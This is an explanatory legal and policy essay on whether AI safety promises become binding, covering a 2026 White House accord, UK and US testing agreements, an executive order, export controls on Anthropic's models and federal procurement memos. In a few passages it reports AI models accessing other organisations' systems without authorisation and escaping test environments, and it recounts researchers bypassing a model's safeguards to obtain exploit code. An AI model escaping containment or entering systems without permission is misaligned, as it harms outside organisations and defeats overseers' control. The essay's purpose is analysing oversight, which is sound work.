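# Government agreements and procurement contracts as ways to make AI safety commitments binding

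## What makes a promise to government enforceable

Companies that develop advanced AI have made many public promises about safety, such as testing their models before release or letting outside experts examine them. Most of these are voluntary commitments, which create no legal duty by themselves. A company that breaks one may lose trust, but the government cannot sue it for that alone. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also test these companies' models under written agreements, US civilian agencies buy their AI services under federal procurement rules, and the Pentagon buys them under defence contracts. Any of these arrangements could turn a safety promise into a legal duty if the document meets certain legal conditions.

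### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a safety promise that meets few of those conditions. Trump prefers to call AI of every kind "super intelligence" (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). The signatories were the chief executives of Google (Sundar Pichai), Anthropic (Dario Amodei), Meta (Mark Zuckerberg) and the chipmaker Nvidia (Jensen Huang), along with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Elon Musk for xAI (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the White House lunch where the executives agreed the text, but neither company signed. Zuckerberg had circulated a draft beforehand (Stan, 2026, *‘This is a start’: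 Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*), and Huang helped gather support for it.

The text fills one page, plus a page of signatures. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) gives much of the wording. Each company is to have four layers of control:

1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as its makers intend) during training and deployment. They cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should also stop models from hacking or entering technical systems in unintended ways.
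2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and makes sure the company fixes any faults.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from the control teams and the auditors, and makes sure the company deals with what they find.

Recent incidents prompted the words about hacking. Mascellino writes that Anthropic had reported four cases of its Claude models accessing other organisations' systems without authorisation, and that Meta and OpenAI had disclosed tests in which models reached beyond the test environment.

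The published text of the Accord contains no penalties or enforcement mechanism (The News International, 2026, *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?*). Trump told reporters that it was "morally binding". House Speaker Mike Johnson went further before its release and spoke of "consequences" for companies that fall short (Gold and Talcott, 2026, *Trump, Johnson preview a new AI self-policing pact*). Trump also suggested a committee of about ten people to "watch over the whole enterprise" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Read the deal*).

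The deadlines for these pledges came later. The administration's AI task force adopted its charter on 15 October. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) describes this as the start of a 120-day window for working out how the government should handle AI. On 3 December the task force's members met the six companies and agreed a timetable. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, quotes the White House statement on the outcome. By 31 December 2026 the companies are to form their internal teams, hire their external auditors and announce how they will put the internal controls in place. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. By the same day each company "will aim to" have an independent board committee meet and review its compliance. The pledges are still voluntary, and there is no deadline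 for the auditors to finish, as Stan (2026) observes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

People close to the Accord disagreed about how much it settled. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, while Amodei called the Accord only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, dismissed it, saying that self-regulation by big technology companies had been "a proven failure" (ABC News, 2026, *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police*). One advantage of the voluntary route is speed. The idea arose at a state dinner the week before the signing, and nine weeks after the signing the companies had accepted dates, which is much faster than Congress usually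 legislates. But in early December the first deadline had not yet arrived, so nobody knew whether the companies would meet it, and the government had no legal means of making them.

In July 2023 seven companies, including Microsoft and Amazon, made voluntary commitments to the Biden administration that were to remain in effect until regulations covered substantially the same issues (Davis Wright Tremaine, *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies*, 2023). The law firm A&O Shearman noted at the time that neither side suggested the commitments had the force of law.

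### The elements of a binding contract

When someone claims to have a contract with the federal government, US courts require four things: definite terms, intent by both sides to be bound, consideration (something each side gives in exchange), and an official with actual authority to commit the government. The Federal Circuit, the appeals court that hears most disputes over federal contracts, applied this test in *City of Cincinnati v. United States* (1998), among other cases. The Accord meets some of these requirements better than others.

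The *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of American contract law, treats terms as certain enough if a court can use them to tell whether a breach has happened and to choose a remedy. "Robust internal controls" fails that test, because two honest engineers could disagree about whether a company's controls were robust. The December dates are an improvement, since a judge could find out whether Meta had hired an external auditor by 31 December. But the judge could not say what the auditor should have had access to or how deep the audit should have gone, because the companies have not agreed on either. The standards due in January are "internal", so each company will write its own rules. And a company that only promised to "aim to" hold a board meeting has kept its promise if it tried and failed.

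Whether the signatories intended to be legally bound is a closer question than the phrase "morally binding" suggests. Courts judge intent by what the parties said and did, not by what they privately thought. Under American law, the parties need not state that they intend to be legally bound, but a clear sign that they do not can prevent a contract from forming. English law, which matters for agreements with AISI, requires an intention to create legal relations and presumes it between businesses dealing commercially. In the Accord, the signatories say that "each of our companies are committed to doing this", and the published text does not disclaim legal effect. But on the day of the Accord, one signatory told the press that the obligation was moral. The companies also wrote that it might make sense to "codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time, which suggests that they did not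 see the steps as legal duties already.

The Accord is weakest on exchange, because the government offers nothing in return for the companies' promises. Consideration need not be money, so an agency could offer access to classified threat information or a promise to keep a company's secrets. The companies did not gain freedom from regulation by signing, because Trump had already promised it. Rugaber and colleagues report that he said publicly earlier that day that the government would not limit the development of AI or support calls for "guardrails". The companies also wrote that they would carry out the controls "regardless of whether this is required", and a promise that does not depend on what the other side does is hard to describe as a bargain.

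Two arguments might get around this problem, but neither would help much. The first is that the six companies exchanged promises with one another, but then the right to enforce those promises would belong to rival companies. The second is promissory estoppel, which allows a court to enforce a promise without any exchange if someone reasonably relied on it. The government would have to show that it acted, or refrained from acting, because of the Accord, which is hard to argue because it had already stated its opposition to new restrictions.

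### Who can sign for the government

The federal government usually isn't bound by an agreement that its official had no authority to make, even if the other party reasonably believed the official had that authority. A private company, by contrast, may have to honour a deal that its sales director made without the board's approval if the customer reasonably believed the director could make it. The leading case on the federal rule is *Federal Crop Insurance Corp. v. Merrill*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1947.

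In the spring of 1945, the Merrills, who farmed wheat in Idaho, applied for insurance from the Federal Crop Insurance Corporation, a government body. They told the local committee that acted as its agent that they were planting 460 acres of spring wheat, 400 of them on land already sown with winter wheat. The committee told them the whole crop was insurable, and the corporation accepted their application, which did not mention the reseeding. Drought destroyed most of the crop that July. The corporation refused to pay for the reseeded acres because a regulation published in the *Federal Register*, the government's official journal, excluded them. The Supreme Court sided with the corporation by five votes to four. It held that anyone who deals with the government takes the risk that an official has exceeded his authority, even if the official did not know its limits.

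Justice Robert Jackson, dissenting in *Merrill*, thought it absurd to assume that every farmer who insures a crop knows what is in the *Federal Register*. An AI company with a large legal department could hardly claim the same ignorance, and courts have applied the decision to businesses ever since.

For most federal purchases, the necessary authority belongs to a contracting officer, an official with a written appointment to sign, change and end contracts up to stated limits. High rank alone does not give an official this authority. If a senior defence official assures a developer in a meeting that the armed forces will never use its model for a certain purpose, the developer probably cannot enforce that assurance unless someone with contracting authority puts it into the agreement. Likewise, a programme manager who tells a developer to skip a safety test this quarter has usually not changed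 the contract, so the developer still owes the test.

Trump stressed that "I signed it as president", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon*. His signature gives the Accord political weight. The text contains no promise by the government, so it hardly matters here whether his signature could also have committed the government to a contract.

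### Legal forms in order of force

Promises between developers and the US government come in five main forms. From weakest to strongest, they are:

1. A public pledge, such as the Accord or the 2023 commitments. The company announces what it will do, and no one acquires a contractual right to make it do so.
2. A memorandum of understanding (MOU), a written statement of what two parties intend to do. The parties usually word it so that it is not legally binding, and either can normally walk away.
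3. A cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), a form that Congress created in 1986 for joint research between a federal laboratory and an outside party. It is binding. The laboratory may contribute staff, equipment and facilities, but it may not pay its partner.
4. An other transaction agreement, which a US agency makes outside most of the ordinary purchasing rules. The Pentagon often uses this form for prototypes. It is binding and can involve large sums, but the parties negotiate most of the terms themselves, including what happens if one of them defaults.
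5. A contract under the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the main rulebook for US government purchases. It is binding, and it comes with standard clauses on matters such as inspection, disputes and termination, as well as an established system of boards and courts to hear claims.

The order reflects how much the law supplies when something goes wrong, from almost nothing for a pledge to a good deal for a FAR contract, even if the parties never negotiated it. An agency that pays a developer every month can also stop paying, whereas a laboratory working under a CRADA makes no payments to its partner and must rely on other pressure, such as ending the collaboration.

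The ranking is only a rough guide, because documents of the same type can contain very different terms. A FAR contract for an office chatbot gives the government no rights over safety testing unless its terms include them. A CRADA in which a developer agrees to hand over a model thirty days before release would do more for safety, although CRADAs rank two places lower. A court could also treat a document titled "memorandum of understanding" as a contract if the parties wrote definite duties into it, exchanged something of value and had the right officials sign. Government lawyers therefore tend to state in an MOU that it creates no legal obligations.

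### Four questions to ask of any safety promise

Arrangements differ in whom the promise binds, to whom it is owed, what counts as a breach, and what consequences a breach has.

The Accord shows why the first question, who is bound, matters. Mascellino lists xAI as Musk's company among the signatories, while The News International and the White House's account of the December meeting list SpaceX. The difference is harmless in a political statement, but in a contract it could decide which company owes the duty and whose assets could be claimed for a breach.

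A contract can also bind the government, and much of the recent conflict over AI contracts concerns terms that do. A developer may include a usage limit, which forbids the agency to use its model in certain ways. If the agency instead insists on a term allowing "any lawful use", the developer gives up its say over every use the law permits. A testing agreement may bind both sides, requiring the developer to provide access and the institute to protect what it learns. Even a fully enforceable contract may therefore do little for safety if the duty falls on a party other than the one whose conduct creates the risk.

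Who can enforce a company's duty depends on whom the company owes it to. The Accord's signatories wrote that the four layers would give "each company, its customers, and the public confidence" in the technology. Even in a true contract, such wording would rarely let a member of the public sue. In *Astra USA v. Santa Clara County* (2011), drug manufacturers had signed agreements with the US health department that capped prices for certain hospitals and clinics. A California county that ran some of them sued the manufacturers for overcharging. The Supreme Court held that the county could not enforce the agreements, although they existed to benefit facilities like its own. Those agreements repeated duties already in a statute, so the case does not settle every dispute of this kind. Still, the value of a safety term in a government contract will generally depend on how willing the government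 is to enforce it.

Enforcing a promise depends on its wording, which determines what counts as a breach, and on whether anyone outside the company would find out about one. Under the Accord, the external auditors report to a committee of the company's own board. Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, welcomed the auditors but wanted them to report to a federal agency instead, according to The News International. His change would matter even if the Accord stayed voluntary, because the agency would learn when a company failed an audit.

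Sacks has argued that existing security laws would punish companies that neglect the problem. Safety advocates reply, in the same report, that those laws apply only once the damage is done. A contract can apply sooner, since failing to run a promised test is itself a breach, whether or not the model later causes harm. The government can then claim damages even if the contract does not mention them. But damages normally compensate for a provable loss, and if a contractor skipped a test on a model that then worked well, the government might struggle to show that it had lost anything.

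## Testing agreements with the US and UK AI institutes

The British institute, AISI, and its American counterpart, CAISI, test advanced models for abilities that could threaten national security, such as hacking. Neither has the legal power to make a company hand over a model, so both rely on agreements with developers. AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. By November 2026, CAISI had been renamed CAISSI. According to NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the center's job includes establishing "voluntary agreements" with developers.

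### The British memoranda

In 2025 DSIT published MOUs with three developers: the *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025), the *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) and the *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025). Most of their text concerns other matters, such as the use of AI in public services. These are the terms that bear on testing:

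| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 14 February 2025 | 21 July 2025 | 11 December 2025 |
| Work with AISI | The parties "will continue their research collaboration" on capabilities and security risks | Collaboration "may include" a wider partnership and a new programme for sharing technical information | Joint research, more exchange of information, and "priority technical access" to frontier models |
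| Duration | Not stated | Not stated | 36 months |
| Legal status | Not legally binding | Not legally binding | Not legally binding |
| Effect on procurement | Does not prejudice future decisions | Does not prejudice future decisions | Neither an advantage nor a disadvantage |

OpenAI's memorandum is the loosest. The company and the government "will collaborate" to understand and reduce risks, but every specific activity comes after the words "may include", and one of them is only "exploring" joint safety research. OpenAI could do none of these things and still comply with the text. Anthropic's "will continue" is firmer, but it refers to an existing partnership with AISI whose terms are not in the memorandum, so readers cannot tell from the memorandum alone how much collaboration would be enough.

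The promise of "priority technical access" in Google DeepMind's memorandum comes closest to a duty that someone could check, but the parties did not define "priority", list the models, or agree that access would come before release. Google DeepMind could therefore give AISI a model on the morning of its launch and reasonably argue that it had kept its promise.

Google DeepMind's memorandum also looks the most like a contract. It names the parties precisely, as the Secretary of State acting for the Crown and Google LLC of Mountain View, California, and it runs for three years from the last signature. But the parties declared it "voluntary, not legally binding", as in the other two memoranda, and English courts respect such statements. In *Rose and Frank v. Crompton* (1925), a British paper manufacturer had ended a distribution arrangement with an American firm early. The House of Lords held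 that the American firm could not enforce the arrangement, because the two companies had written that it was not a "legal agreement". The three-year term is therefore how long the parties expect to cooperate, and either could stop sooner without owing the other anything.

In the same case, the Lords held that orders the manufacturer had already accepted were binding contracts, even though the wider arrangement was not. DSIT's memoranda similarly allow for binding agreements, because they are "without prejudice" to them. For example, AISI and a developer could sign an enforceable confidentiality agreement or a contract to test a particular model.

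The clauses on procurement keep testing separate from government purchasing. Google DeepMind's is the most explicit. Under it, taking part will "neither advantage nor disadvantage" the company in competitions for government work. This matters because the same memorandum covers a possible "Gemini for Government" offer, and a rival could complain if Google seemed to be earning contracts by helping AISI. British procurement law generally requires public bodies to treat suppliers alike. However, the clause means the government gives up the option of using contracts to reward cooperation or penalize refusal.

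AISI does get to test models on these terms. Anthropic reported that AISI helped test the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 in the weeks before the model's launch in June 2026. The memoranda would matter more if a company refused testing, but AISI could then only complain, in private or in public.

### The American agreements

The US institute signed its first MOUs, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the MOUs set up a framework for the institute to receive major new models from each company before and after public release. The institute planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to the companies.

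On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with three more developers, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. NIST said CAISI had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect directives from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, but did not explain which terms had changed. Axios reported in *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) that a spokesperson had confirmed that the arrangements with Anthropic and OpenAI now "reflect updated MOUs". Parties can also renegotiate a binding contract, but either one can insist on keeping the old terms.

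The May announcement is the best public evidence of what happens under these agreements. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models. That figure appears to combine tests before and after release, and NIST did not list the models, so outsiders cannot work out what share of new models CAISI tested before release. Developers "frequently" supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards, which lets testers measure what a model can do rather than how often it refuses. Staff from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings.

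CAISI seems to have little influence once it has found a problem. NIST wrote that the agreements support "voluntary product improvements". Nothing in the announcement suggests that a developer would have to fix a model or delay its release if CAISI discovered that the model could help an amateur attack a power grid.

NIST summarised these agreements without publishing their texts, and in May it did not say whether the three new ones were MOUs or had another legal form. Anyone can request such documents under the Freedom of Information Act, but the Act exempts confidential commercial information, so the government could redact the most important terms.

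NIST has published one agreement for testing language models under a different programme, ARIA (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI), to which outside organisations submit their systems. The *ARIA Data Transfer Agreement Reference* allows NIST to use its tests for exploratory research, but not for "operational, oversight, reporting, or certification purposes". An agreement can therefore define the testing carefully and still rule out using the results to regulate the developer.

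CAISI's position is also insecure. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that no statute gives the centre its responsibilities, which include managing these agreements. The administration can therefore reassign them. Chris Fall, who became CAISI's director in April 2026, left after three months, according to Derek Johnson of the news site CyberScoop. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that the White House had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office. Even if developers owed CAISI binding duties, it might not be free to decide when to enforce them.

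### A binding alternative that NIST already uses

NIST has used a more binding form, the cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), which federal laboratories use for joint research with outside parties. When it set up a consortium on AI safety, it required members to sign a CRADA unless the law prevented them. In its November 2023 call for members, NIST asked organisations to contribute resources such as technical expertise, data, models, computing infrastructure or space for researchers.

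The statute behind CRADAs supplies several terms that an MOU lacks. The parties must commit resources to specified research. The laboratory must not disclose trade secrets it receives from its partner, and it can keep some results of the joint work confidential for up to five years, even if someone requests them under the Freedom of Information Act. A developer worried about leaks might therefore be better off with a CRADA than with an MOU.

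Exit and liability depend more on the clauses that each agency drafts. The model CRADA of the US Public Health Service, which the National Institutes of Health uses, shows how one agency handles them:

- **Exit.** Either side can end the agreement at any time with 60 days' written notice.
- **Disputes.** The people who signed the agreement try to settle a dispute first, and then a senior official proposes a solution. After that, a party can use any other remedies the law allows, including going to court.
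- **Liability.** Neither side guarantees that the research will succeed or that its results will be useful. The outside partner covers the government's losses if the partner's own use of the results causes harm. The government accepts liability only under the Federal Tort Claims Act, which allows some negligence claims against it.

A testing duty can be useful even if a developer can easily leave the agreement. Suppose a developer had to give CAISI each model 30 days before release and could leave with 60 days' notice. To avoid having a model tested, it would have to give notice at least 60 days before it was due to hand the model over. CAISI would then learn that something was wrong while there was still time to ask questions.

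The consortium's agreements, however, cover joint research into how to measure and evaluate AI and do not require members to submit unreleased models. In 2026 NIST changed the consortium's focus to "AI innovation and adoption", dropped "Safety Institute" from its name and invited new members.

### The executive order of June 2026

Trump added another voluntary arrangement on 2 June 2026 through Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It concerns models with advanced cyber capabilities and gives the leading roles to national security agencies and the Treasury. The order required them to consult the Commerce Department, through the head of NIST, but does not mention CAISI.

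The order gave the agencies 60 days to set up a process with these parts:

1. The agencies develop classified tests of cyber capability and set a threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, decides whether a model is above it. If so, the model is a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is building would qualify.
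3. The developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

The 30 days are a maximum, so a developer that offered two days would still be within the framework. The period ends when the model is released to trusted partners, which may be before the public release. This helps safety because the government sees the model before any other outsider. But the process covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking would fall outside it.

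Trump ruled out two ways the framework might have become binding. Nothing in the section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence or permit for releasing a model. The order also has a clause, common to most executive orders, that gives nobody a right to sue the government over it. If an official leaked a developer's secrets, the developer would therefore need to rely on another law or a separate confidentiality agreement.

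The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished its voluntary framework for testing AI models. It did not release the document or disclose the measures testers would use or a starting date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). Officials had no plans to publish the framework, and only a select group of companies would know the details (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). It was still unpublished on 10 September (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

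Secrecy makes sense for the tests, since a published list of hacking tasks would help developers train their models to pass and might help attackers too. It is harder to justify for the rules on who must do what and by when. In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists, a research and advocacy group, objected that the NSA's director both sets the standard and judges which models meet it, and that the government has no public criteria for choosing trusted partners. It proposed that independent federally funded research centres assess the models and that NIST publish the criteria, with final decisions left to the government.

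The order also caused confusion about CAISI's role. Some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Gizmodo covered in *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. CAISI was expected to continue its evaluations, but it was unclear whether it could still share its findings publicly.

### Export controls on Anthropic's models

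Ten days after the order, the government showed that it could stop a release even though it had no licensing system for AI. On 9 June Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It had given a small number of partners Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, for defensive cybersecurity work. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality at short notice, so it shut off both models for everyone.

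Anthropic gave its account of the cause in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the demonstration. It concluded that the technique had not exposed any abilities unique to Mythos. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but it also wrote that CAISI's researchers had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".

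Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the US government, AISI, private organisations and its own teams had spent thousands of hours in total trying to defeat the model's safeguards before launch. A person close to the company said that the government had approved the release, according to teiss' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. If so, the approval did not protect Anthropic from the directive three days later. A binding agreement might at least have recorded what the government had tested and what its approval meant.

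The Commerce Department relied on export law, using a confidential letter to tell one company that it now needed a licence for a particular item. Two analyses questioned whether the law allows this. In *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the law firm Mayer Brown noted that the department had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely, without receiving the underlying technology, is not an export. Congress was also considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the department might not already have it. One of the rules in the letter concerns military intelligence in particular countries, including China and Russia, but the department applied it to foreigners everywhere.

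*Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a Harvard Law Review essay, focused on the rule that treats giving technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. The rule requires a "release" of the technology, and someone who types a question into Fable never sees its code or its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. The government could reply that a user with enough of a model's answers can train a copy of it. The essay responds that people can also reconstruct source code from a finished program, yet the rule does not cover finished programs.

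One of Anthropic's customers, Legion LegalTech, sued on 23 June, arguing that the department had exceeded its authority. The controls ended a week later, so the court may have nothing left to decide. The legal question could then stay open until the government imposes similar controls again.

The government lifted the controls in stages as Anthropic made promises. On 26 June Lutnick allowed certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5. He wrote in his letter, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic's Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*, that Anthropic had "committed to work with the U.S. government" on protocols, standards and releases. On 30 June he removed the remaining restrictions. According to the German broadcaster DW, he wrote in a second letter that Anthropic had committed to look for security risks and deal with them, cooperate on protocols for current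 and future models, and report malicious activity to the government. Lutnick added that the restrictions could return if Anthropic did not keep those commitments.

These promises are as vague as many voluntary ones, but breaking them could have far worse consequences for Anthropic. The vagueness helps the government because Lutnick can decide whether Anthropic has cooperated enough, whereas in a contract case it would help the company, because a judge has to be able to identify a breach. Congress also exempted most decisions under the export statute from the usual procedures for challenging an agency in court. A developer may find an unclear promise backed by this power more worrying than a clear contractual duty.

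Anthropic published more specific commitments on the same day. It said it would give the government earlier access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, along with access to those models' safeguards. It would also quickly report serious ways to bypass the safeguards, provide staff and computing power for joint research, and work with other companies on a common voluntary standard. Anthropic did not say how many days of access it would provide or who would decide which models qualified.

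OpenAI also limited a release that June, after the administration asked it to restrict access to its next model, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in a memo to staff that this was "not our preferred long term model". OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before the action against Anthropic, so fear of export controls cannot explain all of its cooperation. But OpenAI knew about that action by the time it agreed to the limited release.

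Officials continued to call the arrangement voluntary. In July CNBC reported that Anthropic and OpenAI would need government approval for their lists of early-access partners. A White House official replied that the government does not "provide approvals for AI releases", according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*. Both descriptions could be accurate, since no published rule required a company to seek approval, but a company that went ahead without it risked another letter from Lutnick.

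Some members of Congress objected to how the administration had acted. In a *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) from the office of Representative Liccardo, lawmakers told Lutnick that his action appeared to be a significant new use of export powers. The *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) from the office of Senator Schiff called the administration's approach "ad hoc and unpredictable" and warned that it gave customers a reason to switch to Chinese models. But it also said the government "cannot be passive", citing a July incident in which OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into another organisation's network.

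### What a binding testing agreement would need

A binding agreement would have to specify several things that the public documents leave open: which company owes the duty, which models it covers (perhaps defined by their capabilities or the computing power used in training), how many days before release testers get access, and what kind of access they get, including whether they receive a version without safeguards. In Britain, the parties would also have to leave out the sentence that makes the memoranda non-binding. In the United States, an official with the necessary authority would have to sign, and the government would have to offer something in return, such as tests that draw on classified knowledge of how foreign hackers work.

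The hardest term to write covers what the developer must do after a bad result. A duty to hand over a model is fairly easy to check, but a duty to fix "serious" problems could lead to disputes about which problems are serious, and a duty to delay the release would give the institute something close to a veto. As a compromise, the agreement could require the developer to respond in writing to each finding and to delay the release briefly if the institute asks. Because the government would struggle to prove a loss from a missed test, the parties could also agree that the developer will not release a model until the institute has had its full testing period. A court might order the developer to keep that promise, although American courts decide for themselves whether such an order is appropriate.

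Both sides have reasons to prefer something looser, including speed and flexibility. CAISI began working informally with developers early in the Trump administration, according to Johnson, and it might have tested fewer models if lawyers had first had to agree on every term. NIST wrote in May that its agreements left room to respond to rapid advances in AI. A fixed threshold that makes sense this year could soon cover every model on the market, or none of the important ones.

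A stronger reason is that testing depends on trust. Developers give CAISI versions of their models without safeguards, and they may show it weaknesses that it would not have found alone. If every finding could lead to a lawsuit or a blocked release, a company's lawyers would probably tell its engineers to hand over only what the contract required. That argument has been somewhat weaker since June 2026, when the government blocked a model whose developer had cooperated with testing. Companies already risk punishment, and they have no contract that defines the grounds for it.

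The government has its own reasons to avoid firm terms. A contract could oblige CAISI to finish tests by a deadline, which might be difficult if several companies released models in the same month. Formally passing a model would also look like official approval, which could embarrass the government if the model later caused harm.

Competition is another obstacle for developers. A company that agrees to wait 30 days before each release gives less careful rivals a month's advantage. Anthropic has asked for the rules to be "codified in strong regulation and applied equally" to all developers of advanced models. This would remove that advantage, which separate agreements could not do.

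A contract would also not have been a reliable defence against the June letter, because American courts do not normally read a government contract as giving up a sovereign power, such as export control, unless it does so in unmistakable terms. CAISI could more realistically promise to put its test results in writing and give them to any agency considering restrictions. Lutnick would then have had CAISI's opinion of Fable 5's safeguards before he signed the June letter.

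## How White House procurement memos become contract terms

Unlike CAISI, civilian agencies pay for the AI they use, and a company that wants to sell to them has to accept their contract terms. The White House shapes those terms through the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sends agencies memos on how to use and buy AI. These memos bind agencies, but a company has to follow their requirements only if an agency writes them into a contract that the company signs.

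### From executive order to signed contract

The rules on political bias in AI have gone through every step of this process:

1. In July 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It told agencies to buy only large language models (LLMs, the kind of AI behind chatbots) that follow two "unbiased AI principles", truth-seeking and ideological neutrality.
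2. On 11 December 2025 OMB issued memo M-26-04, which told agencies how to apply the principles and what information to request from vendors.
3. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their own purchasing procedures.
4. On 6 March 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that other agencies can use, published a draft clause for AI purchases. Its number is GSAR 552.239-7001, after the General Services Administration Acquisition Regulation, GSA's supplement to the FAR.
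5. A contracting officer puts the clause into a contract, and the vendor signs.

Congress can also start the process. In the Advancing American AI Act of 2022, it told OMB to make sure that AI contracts protected privacy and government data, among other things.

The principles don't bind a vendor until the last step, when the agency writes them into the contract. If an agency bought a biased model in January 2026 under a contract that did not mention the principles, the agency may have disobeyed the White House, but the vendor did not break its contract.

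Requirements can also change when agencies turn them into contract terms. Trump's order required agencies to charge vendors for decommissioning costs (the cost of removing a model) if a vendor broke the principles and did not fix the problem within "a reasonable period". GSA's March draft included the charge but left out the period for fixing the problem. It also left out the order's exception allowing developers to build in partisan judgments that users asked for or could easily see. For a while, vendors therefore faced a draft that was stricter than the order.

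Courts occasionally add a clause that an agency left out of a contract. In *G. L. Christian & Associates v. United States* (1963), the Army had cancelled a contract for housing at Fort Polk, Louisiana. The contract lacked the standard clause that lets the government end a contract without a breach by either side, but the Court of Claims treated the clause as part of the contract because regulations required it. Courts do this only for mandatory clauses that express an important, established procurement policy. An OMB memo is not a regulation, so a court would probably not add a missing AI clause based on a memo alone.

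The standard terms for commercial purchases allow changes to a signed contract only by written agreement. GSA often seeks this agreement through a "mass modification" of its Multiple Award Schedule, a catalogue of long-term contracts from which agencies place orders. Inside Government Contracts (2025) explains that GSA uses these modifications to give all Schedule contracts the same terms, often after a change in law or policy. A vendor can refuse, but risks losing its place in the catalogue.

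### What the memos required

OMB issued its first detailed memo on agencies' use of AI, M-24-10, in March 2024, under President Biden. It required agencies to test and monitor AI that could affect people's rights or safety, and to stop using it if they could not meet the requirements. Its advice on generative AI came closer to addressing the risks of advanced models than anything in the later memos. OMB encouraged agencies to write testing and safeguards into their contracts, and to ask for the results of red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. But an agency could ignore this advice and still comply with the memo.

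M-24-18 followed in September 2024 and dealt with purchasing. For AI that could affect rights or safety, contracts had to give agencies the information they needed for their own testing and monitoring, and require vendors to report serious incidents. The memo covered purchases advertised from 23 March 2025. The Trump administration replaced it eleven days later, on 3 April, so it can have shaped very few contracts.

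The replacements were M-25-21, on the use of AI, and M-25-22, on buying it. M-25-21 kept much of the earlier structure. Agencies still had to test "high-impact" AI before using it, assess its effects, monitor it and provide human oversight. M-25-22 concentrated on commercial terms:

- Vendors may not train their commercial models on an agency's non-public data without its consent.
- Agencies should be able to move their data to another supplier.
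- Agencies should be able to monitor how a product performs after they buy it.
- Agencies should favour AI developed and produced in the United States.

OMB dropped the advice to ask for red-teaming results. This was a loss for safety because the extra duties for "high-impact" AI depend on how an agency uses a model, not on what the model can do. An agency that uses a model to decide benefit claims has to test it carefully, but the extra duties do not apply to an office that uses the same model to summarise emails, even if the model could help someone attack a power grid.

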